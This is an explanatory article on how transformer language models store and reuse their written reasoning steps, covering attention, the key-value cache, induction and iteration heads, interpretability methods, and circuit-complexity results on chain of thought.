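# How language models read and reuse their own written reasoning steps

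## How a transformer generates text and looks back at it

A chain of thought is the text a language model generates between a question and its final answer. Given the sum 17 + 25 + 38, a model may write "17 + 25 = 42", then "42 + 38 = 80", before answering 80. The 42 is an intermediate result, which is not in the question but is needed for the second step. Language models produce text in small pieces and process everything already written before producing each new piece, so once the model has written the 42, it becomes part of the input for the text that follows.

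This resembles a person working with pencil and paper, and in some experiments the network does rely on what it wrote, because the answer changes when researchers alter the written result. In others, the network had already computed the answer before it wrote the first step, or it carried the intermediate result in internal numbers that don't appear in the text. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where in the network a value like 42 can be stored and how a later step can access it.

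### Tokens, layers and attention

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. Some models, such as Qwen2.5, give every digit its own token, so 42 takes up two positions in the sequence, while others use a single token for 42.

An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. What a layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it, and different layers can use different directions of the vector, so the stream works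 as shared memory for all the layers. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

Each layer has two parts, an MLP and attention. The MLP, a small feedforward network, processes each position separately. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *How to think step-by-step* that much of a model's memorised factual knowledge seems to sit in the MLPs. Attention is the only way information passes from one position to another.

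An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Its output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ · kₙ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors, d is the dimension of a query, and j and n run over position i and everything before it. The product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query at i matches the key at j. The exponentials turn these products into attention weights α that are positive and sum to 1. The head adds up the values using these weights, and another matrix maps the sum to a vector that is added to the stream at position i. The positions a head reads from, set by the queries and keys, can vary independently of the information it reads there, which is set by the values.

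### The generation loop and the key-value cache

Each pass through the network produces one new token. The program running the model appends this token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. A position in a transformer never attends to later ones, so its keys and values don't change once the network has computed them. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. In *Coding the KV Cache in LLMs*, Raschka built a small model with and without this cache. The cached version ran about five times faster and produced exactly the same text, so the cache saves computation but gives the model no extra ability.

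When an attention head looks back at an earlier position, it reads a key and a value computed from the residual stream there, not the token itself. In the lowest layer, the stream holds little more than the token's own embedding. Twenty layers up, it also holds information that attention has brought in from earlier positions, so a position can encode much more than its own token, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) explains.

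Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream entering that layer, so a result that layer 20 computes at one position can reach later positions only from layer 21 upwards. If the model writes the result out as a token, that token enters at the first layer, and every layer can use it. Proofs that written steps add computing power to a network of fixed depth rely on this difference.

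*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows how much the hidden part can matter. Li gave models a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) together with a status, then changed the status in the cache without recomputing what came after it. This should have flipped the decision if the models were reading it from the status. In Llama-3.1-8B the decision did not change at all, but recomputing all the later positions flipped it completely. The models had already worked out the decision while processing the prompt and stored it at later positions, mostly punctuation marks and line breaks. Transplanting the eight most influential of these positions recovered about three quarters of the flip, while eight random ones recovered almost none. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-2 and Mistral, where eight random positions recovered about half. When Li planted a false conclusion at the influential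 positions, the decision followed it even though the status in the prompt contradicted it.

When the models wrote a chain of thought before deciding, however, updating the status alone was enough, with full recovery in Qwen3-8B. This was because the models referred back to the status itself as they reasoned. So the same model can rely on a stored conclusion when it decides directly and on the original text when it reasons first.

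The cache is also the only place a written number survives. *AbridgeKV* (2026) describes a method that compresses blocks of a model's reasoning into the cache entries of a few special tokens and discards the originals. The experimenters planted a sentence defining a four-digit number and asked for the number up to eight blocks later. Recall did not decline with distance, but it fell to zero when they removed the entries for the block containing the number. For numbers from the model's own solutions, removing the entries only lowered the probability of the later digits from 0.99 to about 0.69, so the model could evidently recover much of such a number some other way.

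Some recent models differ somewhat from the textbook design. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes Laguna XS.2, in which 30 of the 40 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, and the smallest Gemma 4 model, whose upper 20 layers reuse keys and values from lower ones. In such designs, some layers cannot attend directly to an early reasoning step. Most of the circuit studies concern older models without these changes.

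### Where the 42 could come from

Suppose the model has written "17 + 25 = 42" on one line and "42 + 38 =" on the next, and must now produce 80. It could obtain the 42 from any of these places:

- The 42 that opens the second line, which is the nearest copy. A head can fetch the token's identity from it even in the lowest layers.
- The 42 that ends the first line. Its residual stream may also carry the information that this number is the running total.
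- The equals sign on the first line. The network had to have 42 ready at that position in order to write it next, and whatever lower and middle layers worked out there remains in the cache.
- The line break after the first step, if the model stores arithmetic results on separators in the way Li found for decisions.
- The 17 and the 25, in the question or in the first line. The model then adds them a second time and the written 42 plays no part.
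- The end of the question, if the network added the numbers before writing anything. This does happen: *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reports a model that, without writing steps, computes each step's result internally as soon as the step ends.

It might not need 42 at all. The network could have computed 80 while processing the question, or added 25 and 38 first.

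There is direct evidence that a model uses the digit it has written. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B solve two-step problems in which it writes one digit and uses it four tokens later. Swapping the part of the internal state that encodes the digit, at the digit's own position, changed the later result in 81% of problem pairs. The same kind of swap one token earlier, before the model had written the digit, changed which digit it wrote in 61%. Swaps along random directions had no effect at either position. Models can also draw on other sources at the same time. Dutta and colleagues studied Llama-2 7B on logic puzzles about invented creatures and found attention heads that collected the answer in parallel from the question, the worked examples in the prompt and the model's own chain of thought.

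### Induction heads

Before it can add 38, the model has to copy 42 onto the second line, and it has to copy 17, 25 and 38 out of the question. The best-understood copying circuit in transformers is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in small models with two attention layers. Given a sequence containing A B and, later, another A, the circuit predicts B. It works in two stages:

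1. In a lower layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends one place back and adds to B's residual stream the information that A came before it.
2. In a higher layer, at the second A, the induction head issues a query for positions whose preceding token was A. The key at B matches, and the head copies B's identity into the prediction.

One layer cannot do this, because the position of B initially contains no information about A. If there is no match, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes little.

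Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replicated the finding in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). He replaced the heads' learned attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's accuracy remained. For the previous-token head, an exact previous-token pattern preserved 99%. For the induction head, a simple matching rule preserved about 65%, and letting the rule match two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of its contribution unexplained.

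The sum requires a two-token match. When the model has written "17 +", a head that matched only the plus sign would find two candidates in the question, 25 and 38. Matching "17 +" leaves only 25. This fails on the second line because "42 +" doesn't appear in the question, so another mechanism has to track which number comes next. Iteration heads, a related two-layer circuit, do this in models that researchers have fully reverse-engineered.

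Larger models have more than one way of copying text. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), some attention heads in Llama-2-7B attend to the next token to be copied, while others attend to the last token of the next word, which lets them handle a word split into several tokens as one unit.

### What the research tools can and cannot show

The simplest tool is the attention map, a picture of the weights α. A head at the second equals sign can put most of its weight on the 42 even if the model doesn't use the 42. A head has to put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing to fetch, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies the most common such place, the start of the text. Even when a head does fetch something from the 42, the map doesn't show whether it fetched the number or other information stored at the same position.

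Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, make the gap precise. The share of a head's output o that comes from token j is

cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

where vⱼ is the value vector as the head writes it into the stream. A token with a high weight contributes little if its value vector is short, or if that vector points at right angles to the output; if it points the opposite way, the token works against the output. They tested this on four models by deleting the tokens that different measures ranked as important or unimportant, using grade-school maths problems among other texts. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking at every deletion rate. The suspicion is old: *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) had already found many cases in which the highest weight had little effect on the decision. Low attention proves no more than high attention does. In Li's experiment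 the status determined the decision through intermediate positions, with hardly any direct reading.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a value, such as the running total, from internal activations. A successful probe shows that the value is readable, but the model may not use it at that position. Shalev Merin gives a clear example. Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences about the capital of the country where a given city lies, and a probe could read the unnamed country at the last token almost perfectly. Yet replacing the entire internal state at that token with one from another problem did not change the answer, because the model had already used the country at an earlier position. A probe can also miss a value that is present. At the last token of a maths question, a standard probe read a digit from the question with an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.27 (guessing gives 0.10),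 although comparisons between prompts that differed only in that digit showed that it was present. Even with 45,000 training questions, the best probe reached only 0.52.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the network ended there, to show which next token ranks highest at that depth. One can watch 80 rise to the top of the list layer by layer. A 42 that the network stores for later use may never appear, because the unembedding reads a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions and layers can pass values to one another through the rest. Like probes and attention maps, the lens reads the network's activity without changing it.

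To learn what a component does, one has to interfere with it. Ablation switches a component off by setting its output to zero or, less disruptively, to its average over many inputs. Dutta and colleagues used averages because zeros disrupted the whole computation. Any ablation can cause this problem, so a broken answer may mean only that the network received values that don't normally occur in it. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because other heads often compensate for a missing one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which this compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect.

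They recommend activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a different run of the same model. To test whether the model uses the written 42, one would run it on a text whose first line ends in 43, save the activations at that position, and insert them into the run on the text with 42. If the model now writes 81, the sum depends on information at that position. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) applies the method across prompts by moving the state of a single reasoning token, such as an operand or an equals sign, into a prompt that asks for the answer directly.

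Inserting corrupted activations into a good run tests whether a component is necessary, while inserting good activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose the model can reach 80 either through the written 42 or by adding 17 and 25 again. Corrupting only one route changes nothing because the other still works, so an experimenter who tried only this would miss both. Corrupting both routes and then restoring one at a time reveals each of them. By contrast, the sum needs both the 42 and the 38, so corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one does not fix it.

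Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so it misses any component that treats 42 and 43 alike, even an essential one. The results also depend on choices that can seem minor. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the output could lead to different conclusions about the same model. A patching result also may not apply to other kinds of prompt. For example, a route that carries the 42 in two-line sums may have no role in a long proof.

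## Why writing steps extends what a fixed-depth network can compute

A transformer has the same number of layers whether it is adding three numbers or three hundred. Each layer performs one round of attention and MLP computation, and only the layers above it can use the result. A network with L layers can therefore perform at most L rounds in which each depends on the previous one, and extra positions alone don't raise that limit.

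Each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer therefore makes T + 1 passes in sequence and can perform up to (T + 1) × L rounds of computation one after another. With 32 layers and 100 written tokens, that is 3,232 rounds instead of 32. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the network's "effective depth". But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits to the next pass, and everything else a pass computes stays at the layer where it was computed.

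### Composing 64 permutations

A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, and composing two permutations means applying one after the other, which gives another permutation. Composing a list of 64 permutations from left to right takes 63 compositions, each producing a new running result. A model that writes down each running result needs very little depth, because each step only fetches the last result and the next permutation on the list and combines them.

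A model without written steps can compose the 64 permutations in six rounds rather than 63. The grouping of the compositions doesn't matter, so the network can combine neighbours in pairs, leaving 32 permutations, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each halving takes one round because attention can work on all the pairs at once at different positions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses this kind of tree to build transformers that track any process with a fixed number of states. Doubling the list adds one round, so a list of a million permutations needs only 20. Still, for any fixed number of layers, some lists are too long for this method.

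Other computations seem to have no such shortcut. Iterated squaring means squaring a number, taking the remainder after dividing by p, and repeating this on the result, for n squarings in total. Some cryptographic schemes assume that, for suitable p, no amount of parallel hardware can do this much faster than performing the n squarings one after another.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on permutation composition and iterated squaring. The networks could solve the permutation task when they wrote out steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one of five objects. For iterated squaring, a single layer was enough if the network wrote out the intermediate values.

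Written steps also give a network more training signal, which could alone explain the gain. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same partial results at the input positions, where they could not reread their own output. These networks did much worse on the serial tasks, especially with few layers, so rereading contributed to the gain.

### Circuits of fixed depth

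Theorists make the limit precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that compute AND, OR or NOT on true/false values. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit handles inputs of one length only, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Two classes of problem matter here:

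- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when the depth stays fixed as n grows, the size grows no faster than a polynomial in n, and each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output true if more than half of their inputs are true. These gates let a circuit count.

Fixed-depth circuits without majority gates provably cannot compute majority or parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s). TC⁰ circuits, which have majority gates, can compute both.

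A circuit of fixed depth can carry out the arithmetic of one transformer layer, so it can also simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. Li and colleagues proved that if such a transformer answers directly and stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, it can solve only problems in AC⁰. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length n, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. Both limits hold even when the length of the network's vectors is polynomial in n. The TC⁰ proof covers fixed-point numbers, and Li and colleagues left open whether the result also holds for floating-point numbers rounded after every addition.

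Their main theorem concerns written steps. With T written tokens, a fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve, for any T that is polynomial in n. Depth no longer matters, because the network computes one gate per token. Take a circuit with inputs x₁ and x₂, a third gate that computes NOT x₁, and a fourth that computes x₂ AND the third gate. On the input 0, 1 the network proceeds as follows:

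1. At the position of x₂, the position encoding (the part of the vector that marks where a token stands) specifies the next gate: NOT, applied to position 1. Attention fetches the 0, the MLP flips it, and the network writes 1.
2. At the position of that 1, the encoding specifies AND, applied to positions 2 and 3. Attention fetches both values, the MLP combines them, and the network writes 1, which is the answer.

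The theorem stores the circuit's wiring in the position encodings, so it gives a different network for every input length and does not show how to find one by training. Li and colleagues also proved that writing T tokens gives a wide network with logarithmic precision exactly the computational power of T + 1 TC⁰ blocks wired together, with one block per pass.

### How many steps are enough

Writing only a few steps adds almost nothing to what a fixed-depth network can compute. If the network writes ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of thought. A circuit can try them all in parallel, check which one the network would have written, and output the corresponding answer. When the number of tokens grows logarithmically with the input length n, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so the search still fits in a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial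 size.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what longer chains add. Their results, together with those of Li and colleagues, give this scale for networks of fixed depth with logarithmic precision:

| Written tokens for an input of length n | What the network can solve | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Li and colleagues |
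| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | Li and colleagues |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, but nothing that takes much more than quadratic time | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) | Merrill and Sabharwal |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For example, a machine that tracks the running product of permutations has 120 states.

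The proof for longer chains shows one way a network could reread its own steps. The network simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves a head along a tape and reads and writes symbols. It writes a token for every step the machine takes but never writes out the tape. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up all the head movements so far to get the head's position, then looks up the symbol the machine wrote the previous time the head was there.

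The lookup is difficult because attention produces averages rather than sums. A tape head at square 3 is represented as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/20 after twenty, so the two values don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length. Normalising the pair (3/10, 1/10) together with its negatives gives the same vector as doing so for (3/20, 1/20), so a query from step twenty matches a key from step ten. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation.

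Feng and colleagues studied two more familiar problems, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They did the arithmetic modulo a prime so that each number was a single token. If a widely believed conjecture holds, no network of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve either problem at every length without writing steps. With steps, a network with five layers, five heads per layer and constant width can evaluate any expression. Each step does one operation and copies the rest of the expression unchanged.

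They also trained networks on these tasks. Three-layer models that wrote out steps were almost always right, even on equations whose solutions were about 500 tokens long. Models of up to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, although extra depth usually helped. The arithmetic model also did well on expressions with 16 to 18 operators after training on at most 15, which suggests that it learned a procedure rather than simply memorising cases.

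### Which limits rest on unproved assumptions

The claim that direct answers are impossible for arithmetic relies on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹. NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and depth that grows with log n, as in the pairing method for permutations. Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so the same conjecture supports the claim that fixed-depth networks can't do it at every length. Almost all complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved even the weaker statement that TC⁰ differs from P, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). For networks with a fixed number of bits, no conjecture is needed to show that written steps add power, because parity is provably outside AC⁰ and a chain of n steps computes it.

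Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on multi-layer networks with logarithmic precision that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Their task chains L functions, each of which takes the previous function's output and an extra input. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, followed by the extra inputs. A position can't attend to later ones, so the positions that describe the last function can't hold any information about the value it will receive. A network with L layers can solve this task only if its size grows as a power of the prompt length. A small network can solve it with L + 1 layers, or with a single layer if it writes L steps.

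The theorem describes how network size must grow with prompt length n, and it has little bearing on models of practical size. It rules out networks with L layers whose heads × dimension × bits of precision is at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, that threshold is about 1.06, which every real network exceeds. The bound also depends on the extra inputs. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that proving an unconditional bound for plain chains of lookups, such as the teacher of the friend of a given person, appears to be an open problem.

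*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks in which every head reads from exactly one position need chains at least about as long as the input to compute parity, multiply, find a median or decide whether two points in a graph are connected. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture, but it covers only this type of attention. It fixes some of the input so that each activation depends on only a few of the remaining tokens. Fixing those few as well determines every written token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, the answer is then determined while most of the input can still vary, which is impossible for parity because changing any bit changes the answer. In the paper's experiments with ordinary transformers, a model succeeded at parity only when it wrote at least about every third running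 parity.

Brösamle and Eckstein brought the positive results closer to real models. Earlier simulations of Turing machines that took one token per step needed more precise activations as the text grew, and rounding could break them on short texts even with 32 bits. Their version uses ordinary softmax attention and tolerates the 16-bit format common in practice for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, but its depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. They tested this by training small models to solve Sudokus by written search. The models failed once the text grew too long. As the theory predicts, using a larger model fixed this, while 32-bit precision had almost no effect.

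### What training finds

Training may not find a solution even when a network can represent it. Parity is the standard example. It lies in TC⁰, and some transformers can express it without any steps, but ordinary transformers consistently fail to learn it on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues explain this with an earlier result by Hahn and Rofin. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, and the weights that produce such a sensitive function lie in a very narrow region, which training rarely reaches. Writing the running parity removes the problem, because each new token depends only on the previous token and the next bit. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning parity with steps and a much weaker one without them.

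*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured how many training examples the task requires. In its version, the answer is the parity of k secret positions among n bits, and the network has to learn which positions those are. Suppose the input is 0 1 0 1 0 and the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4. Without steps, the network trains on only the input and the answer, 0. No single bit is correlated with the answer, so the data don't indicate that position 2 matters more than position 3. With steps, the network also trains on the running parities 0, 1, 0. Given one running parity, exactly one input bit predicts the next, and the network can learn that correlation.

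Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer network can represent the function without steps, but needs a number of examples exponential in k to learn it. With steps, the number is nearly proportional to n. In the trained network, each written token attends almost entirely to the one secret bit it needs. In experiments with 100 bits, a one-layer model without steps reached the limit on training examples before learning the task at k = 4, while the same model with steps learned it for every k tested, up to 100.

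The negative result depends on the assumption that the network has limited memory and processes each example only a few times. When Wen and colleagues repeated 10,000 examples for 1,000 rounds of training, almost all of their models learned a problem with 20 bits and k = 6 without steps, though five rounds were enough with steps. They also found that Qwen2-7B spreads its attention over fewer tokens when it reads grade-school maths solutions with the steps included. This fits the theory, although attention patterns alone are weaker evidence.

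### Facts that never appear together

Steps can also help for a reason unrelated to depth or the difficulty of a function. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) starts from the question of what the climate of France's capital is like. A page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages connect France directly to an oceanic climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations common in its training data instead of a rare one.

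In terms of probability, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Suppose B is true in 90% of cases where A is true, and C is true in 90% of cases where B is true and in 10% where it is not. Then C is true in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases where A is true. A model that has never seen A and C together tends to give C's overall frequency, which might be 50%. Prystawski and colleagues proved that when the training data show only neighbouring pairs of variables in a chain, going through the intermediate variables always gives a less biased estimate than predicting directly.

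They then trained transformers on samples from networks of 100 linked yes/no variables, in which 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in a sample. Writing intermediate variables improved the estimates for these pairs only when each training sample covered a local neighbourhood of the network. Letting the model choose the intermediate variables worked about as well as supplying the ideal ones. Local samples combined with written steps also needed much less data than training on samples that contained every variable.

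A deep enough network could instead look up Paris and then its climate in a single pass. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* found that models learn to chain facts this way, but they need a great deal of training data, and more layers as the chain gets longer.

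## Iteration heads: finding the next input to combine with the last result

Every step of a long calculation combines a result the model has just written with an input it hasn't used yet. After writing 42 in the sum 17 + 25 + 38, the model needs the 38 from the question. Induction heads can't find it because 42 doesn't appear in the question, so the model has to keep track of its place in the list some other way.

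In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tasks of this kind and found a circuit, the iteration head, that tracks which input to process next. Despite its name, it consists of two attention heads, one in each of two layers, and relies on the MLPs that follow them.

### A task with one new input per step

All the tasks have the form

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

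where x₁ to x_L are the input items, sₜ is the state after t steps, and F is the rule that updates it. The network writes out every state. Cabannes and colleagues used three rules:

- Copying: F(s, x) = x, so the new state is the next input and the old state doesn't matter.
- Parity: F(s, x) = s + x modulo 2, starting from 0, so the states are the running parities.
- A polynomial: F(s, x) = sx + 1 modulo 11, also starting from 0. The input 3, 5, 2 gives the states 1, 6, 2.

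Each training sequence contains, in order, a token that names the task, the L input items, an end-of-input marker, the L states, and a stop token. If the task token is at position 0, item xₜ is at position t, the end marker is at L + 1, and state sₜ is at L + 1 + t.

To write sₜ, the network processes the last token it wrote, sₜ₋₁, at position L + t. The previous state is therefore already in the residual stream, and attention only has to bring in xₜ.

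The network must determine t, but its current position doesn't reveal it. If the input has four items, the token at position 7 is s₂ and the network needs x₃. If the input has five, the token there is s₁ and the network needs x₂. A head in the first layer forms its query from only the token and its position, which can be identical in the two cases because s₁ and s₂ can have the same value, so the network must first determine the input's length.

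### The circuit, step by step

1. The first-layer head attends to the end marker. The marker is always the same token, so a fixed query finds it wherever it stands. The head copies the marker's position, L + 1, into the residual stream, which already holds the current position, L + t.
2. The first-layer MLP computes t = (L + t) − (L + 1) + 1.
3. The second-layer head uses t to form a query that matches the key at position t, and copies the item xₜ from there.
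4. The second-layer MLP now has both sₜ₋₁ and xₜ in the stream. It applies F, and the unembedding turns the result into the next token.

Only the last of these operations depends on whether the task is copying, parity or another rule of this form.

The table follows the circuit through parity on the input 1, 0, 1, 1, where the end marker is at position 5.

| Current position | Token there | t | Item at position t | Token written |
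|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | end marker (stands for s₀ = 0) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 − 5 + 1 = 5 | end marker | stop |

To write s₃, for example, the network is at position 7, which holds s₂. It subtracts the marker's position to get t = 3, reads the 1 at position 3, and adds it to s₂, which is also 1, to get 0 modulo 2. In the last row, the same arithmetic leads the second-layer head to the end marker, which would be a convenient signal to stop.

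"Computes t" is shorthand. The network represents positions as vectors learned in training, not as numbers, and the MLP has to convert a pair of these vectors into a query that matches the right key. For inputs of up to 32 items, it has to map 528 combinations of L and t onto 32 positions.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes iteration heads differently. In its account, the head attends to tokens the model generated earlier and carries an interim result forward, as when "Step 4" leads to "Step 5". In the circuit of Cabannes and colleagues, neither head needs to attend to an earlier state, because the residual stream carries the latest one. One head attends to the end marker and the other to the input. Searching a large model for heads that attend to earlier steps would therefore test for a different mechanism.

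Models do need such a mechanism for ordinary text, though. After a model has written "42 + 38 =", the 42 is several tokens back, so some head has to fetch it. The toy tasks avoid this because each state is a single token with nothing after it. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that the lower layers of large models might condense a whole sentence into something like xₜ or sₜ₋₁, leaving the layers above to do the iteration, but their experiments don't test this.

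### What the trained networks learned

The circuit began as a design on paper. To see whether training would produce it, Cabannes and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. They used 1,024 random sequences of each length from 1 to 32 items and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The networks learned short inputs first, and their accuracy rose in steps.

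The attention maps matched the design. On a parity problem with 29 items, the first-layer head attended to the end marker whenever the network was writing a state, while the second-layer head moved along the input one item at a time. For a given input length, changing the items barely changed the maps, as expected if the heads use position and ignore content.

The experimenters also changed these patterns to check that the networks relied on them. Accuracy stayed perfect when they forced the two heads to follow the ideal pattern and blocked every other route. It fell to near chance when they removed either the first head's attention to the marker or the second head's attention to position t.

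They then compared three kinds of network on the polynomial task, over a range of vector sizes and maximum input lengths: two layers with written steps, two layers answering directly, and one layer with written steps. The two-layer network with steps clearly performed best. This fits the circuit, which needs the steps to store the state and the second layer to use the first layer's information about the input's length.

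Accuracy fell as the vectors got smaller, apparently because of the position subtraction. With large vectors, a network can easily line up hundreds of position pairs with the right keys. With small vectors, the position vectors would have to form special geometric patterns, which these networks had trouble learning. The first-layer head still found the end marker at small sizes, but the second-layer head had trouble finding the right item.

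Some of the smaller networks made the subtraction easier. While reading the input, the first-layer head copied each item one place to the right, so that position 4 held both x₃ and x₄. The second-layer head then had to attend only to even positions, which halved the number of positions the query had to distinguish, and the network selected the required item from the pair. To measure how common such variations were, Cabannes and colleagues counted how often each head put more than half of its weight on the position the design predicts. The first-layer head nearly always did so, except when all the inputs were very short. The second-layer head varied more, and the scores differed noticeably between similar settings. The researchers trained only one network per setting, so some of this variation is due to chance.

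A similar circuit appeared in a larger network with three layers and two heads per layer, but several heads in different layers shared each job. In a model with hundreds of heads, an iteration circuit could be much harder to recognise than in the two-layer case.

### Moving the circuit to another task

If the attention heads only find the next item, a network that has learned one task should be able to learn another by changing F alone. Cabannes and colleagues trained a network on copying and then retrained only its second-layer MLP on parity. It reached 100% accuracy on parity in fewer than 20 epochs. Both attention layers worked unchanged on parity, where each new state depends on the old one, even though they had been trained on copying, where the old state is irrelevant.

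The division isn't always this clear. In other settings, the update rule was spread over the second-layer MLP, the matrices that determine what the second head reads and writes, and the unembedding. How an MLP carries out such an update and whether individual neurons come to represent particular states are separate questions.

A second experiment examined whether training on the polynomial task first helps a network learn parity. Learning parity from scratch took about 1,000 epochs, averaged over 100 runs with inputs of up to 16 items. The polynomial task was faster to learn, and a network trained on it for 200 epochs had already formed the iteration head. When the experimenters switched this network to parity, it began to reuse the circuit within 30 epochs. It learned parity in fewer than 300 epochs in total, including the 200 on the polynomial.

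Parity only requires adding bits, yet it is harder to learn than the polynomial, which requires multiplication modulo 11. Cabannes and colleagues suspect this is because parity can be computed in too many ways. The order of the bits doesn't affect the result, so a network can process them one at a time, add them all at once, or combine them in some other order, and training may push it towards several of these methods at the same time. Order does matter for the polynomial (the inputs 3, 5, 2 give a final result of 2, but 3, 2, 5 give 5), so fewer methods work, and the iteration head is one of them. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Networks trained on parity alone varied widely between runs in how closely they followed the iteration pattern.

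Cabannes and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics in the training data might similarly help language models by inducing circuits that other tasks can use. The experiment doesn't show this, because a two-layer network moving between two tasks with the same layout is a very different case.

### Parity without an iteration head

In a longer study of parity, with 5,000 epochs of training, networks with vectors of 32 numbers did better on inputs of up to 32 bits when they answered directly than when they wrote steps. For networks of this size, subtracting positions was harder than the direct method. A network that answers directly can average the bits by giving them equal attention weight, and the MLP then only has to work out from the average whether the number of 1s is odd. Thirty-two bits is short, though, and ordinary transformers fail to learn this shortcut on long inputs. Larger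 networks that answered directly also tended to memorise the training data, whereas larger networks that wrote steps were more likely to learn the rule.

One-layer networks learned to write correct parity steps too, even though an iteration head needs two layers. Cabannes and colleagues concluded that fundamentally different circuits must exist for this task. Networks with very small position vectors also learned parity without forming the iteration pattern. So correct running parities alone don't show that a model is using an iteration head.

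### When one layer is enough

The second layer is necessary because the input length varies. If every input has the same length, position 7 always needs the same item, and a single head can learn a fixed rule for each position. The one-layer network in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) always receives the same number of bits, which lets it choose the earlier tokens to combine by position alone.

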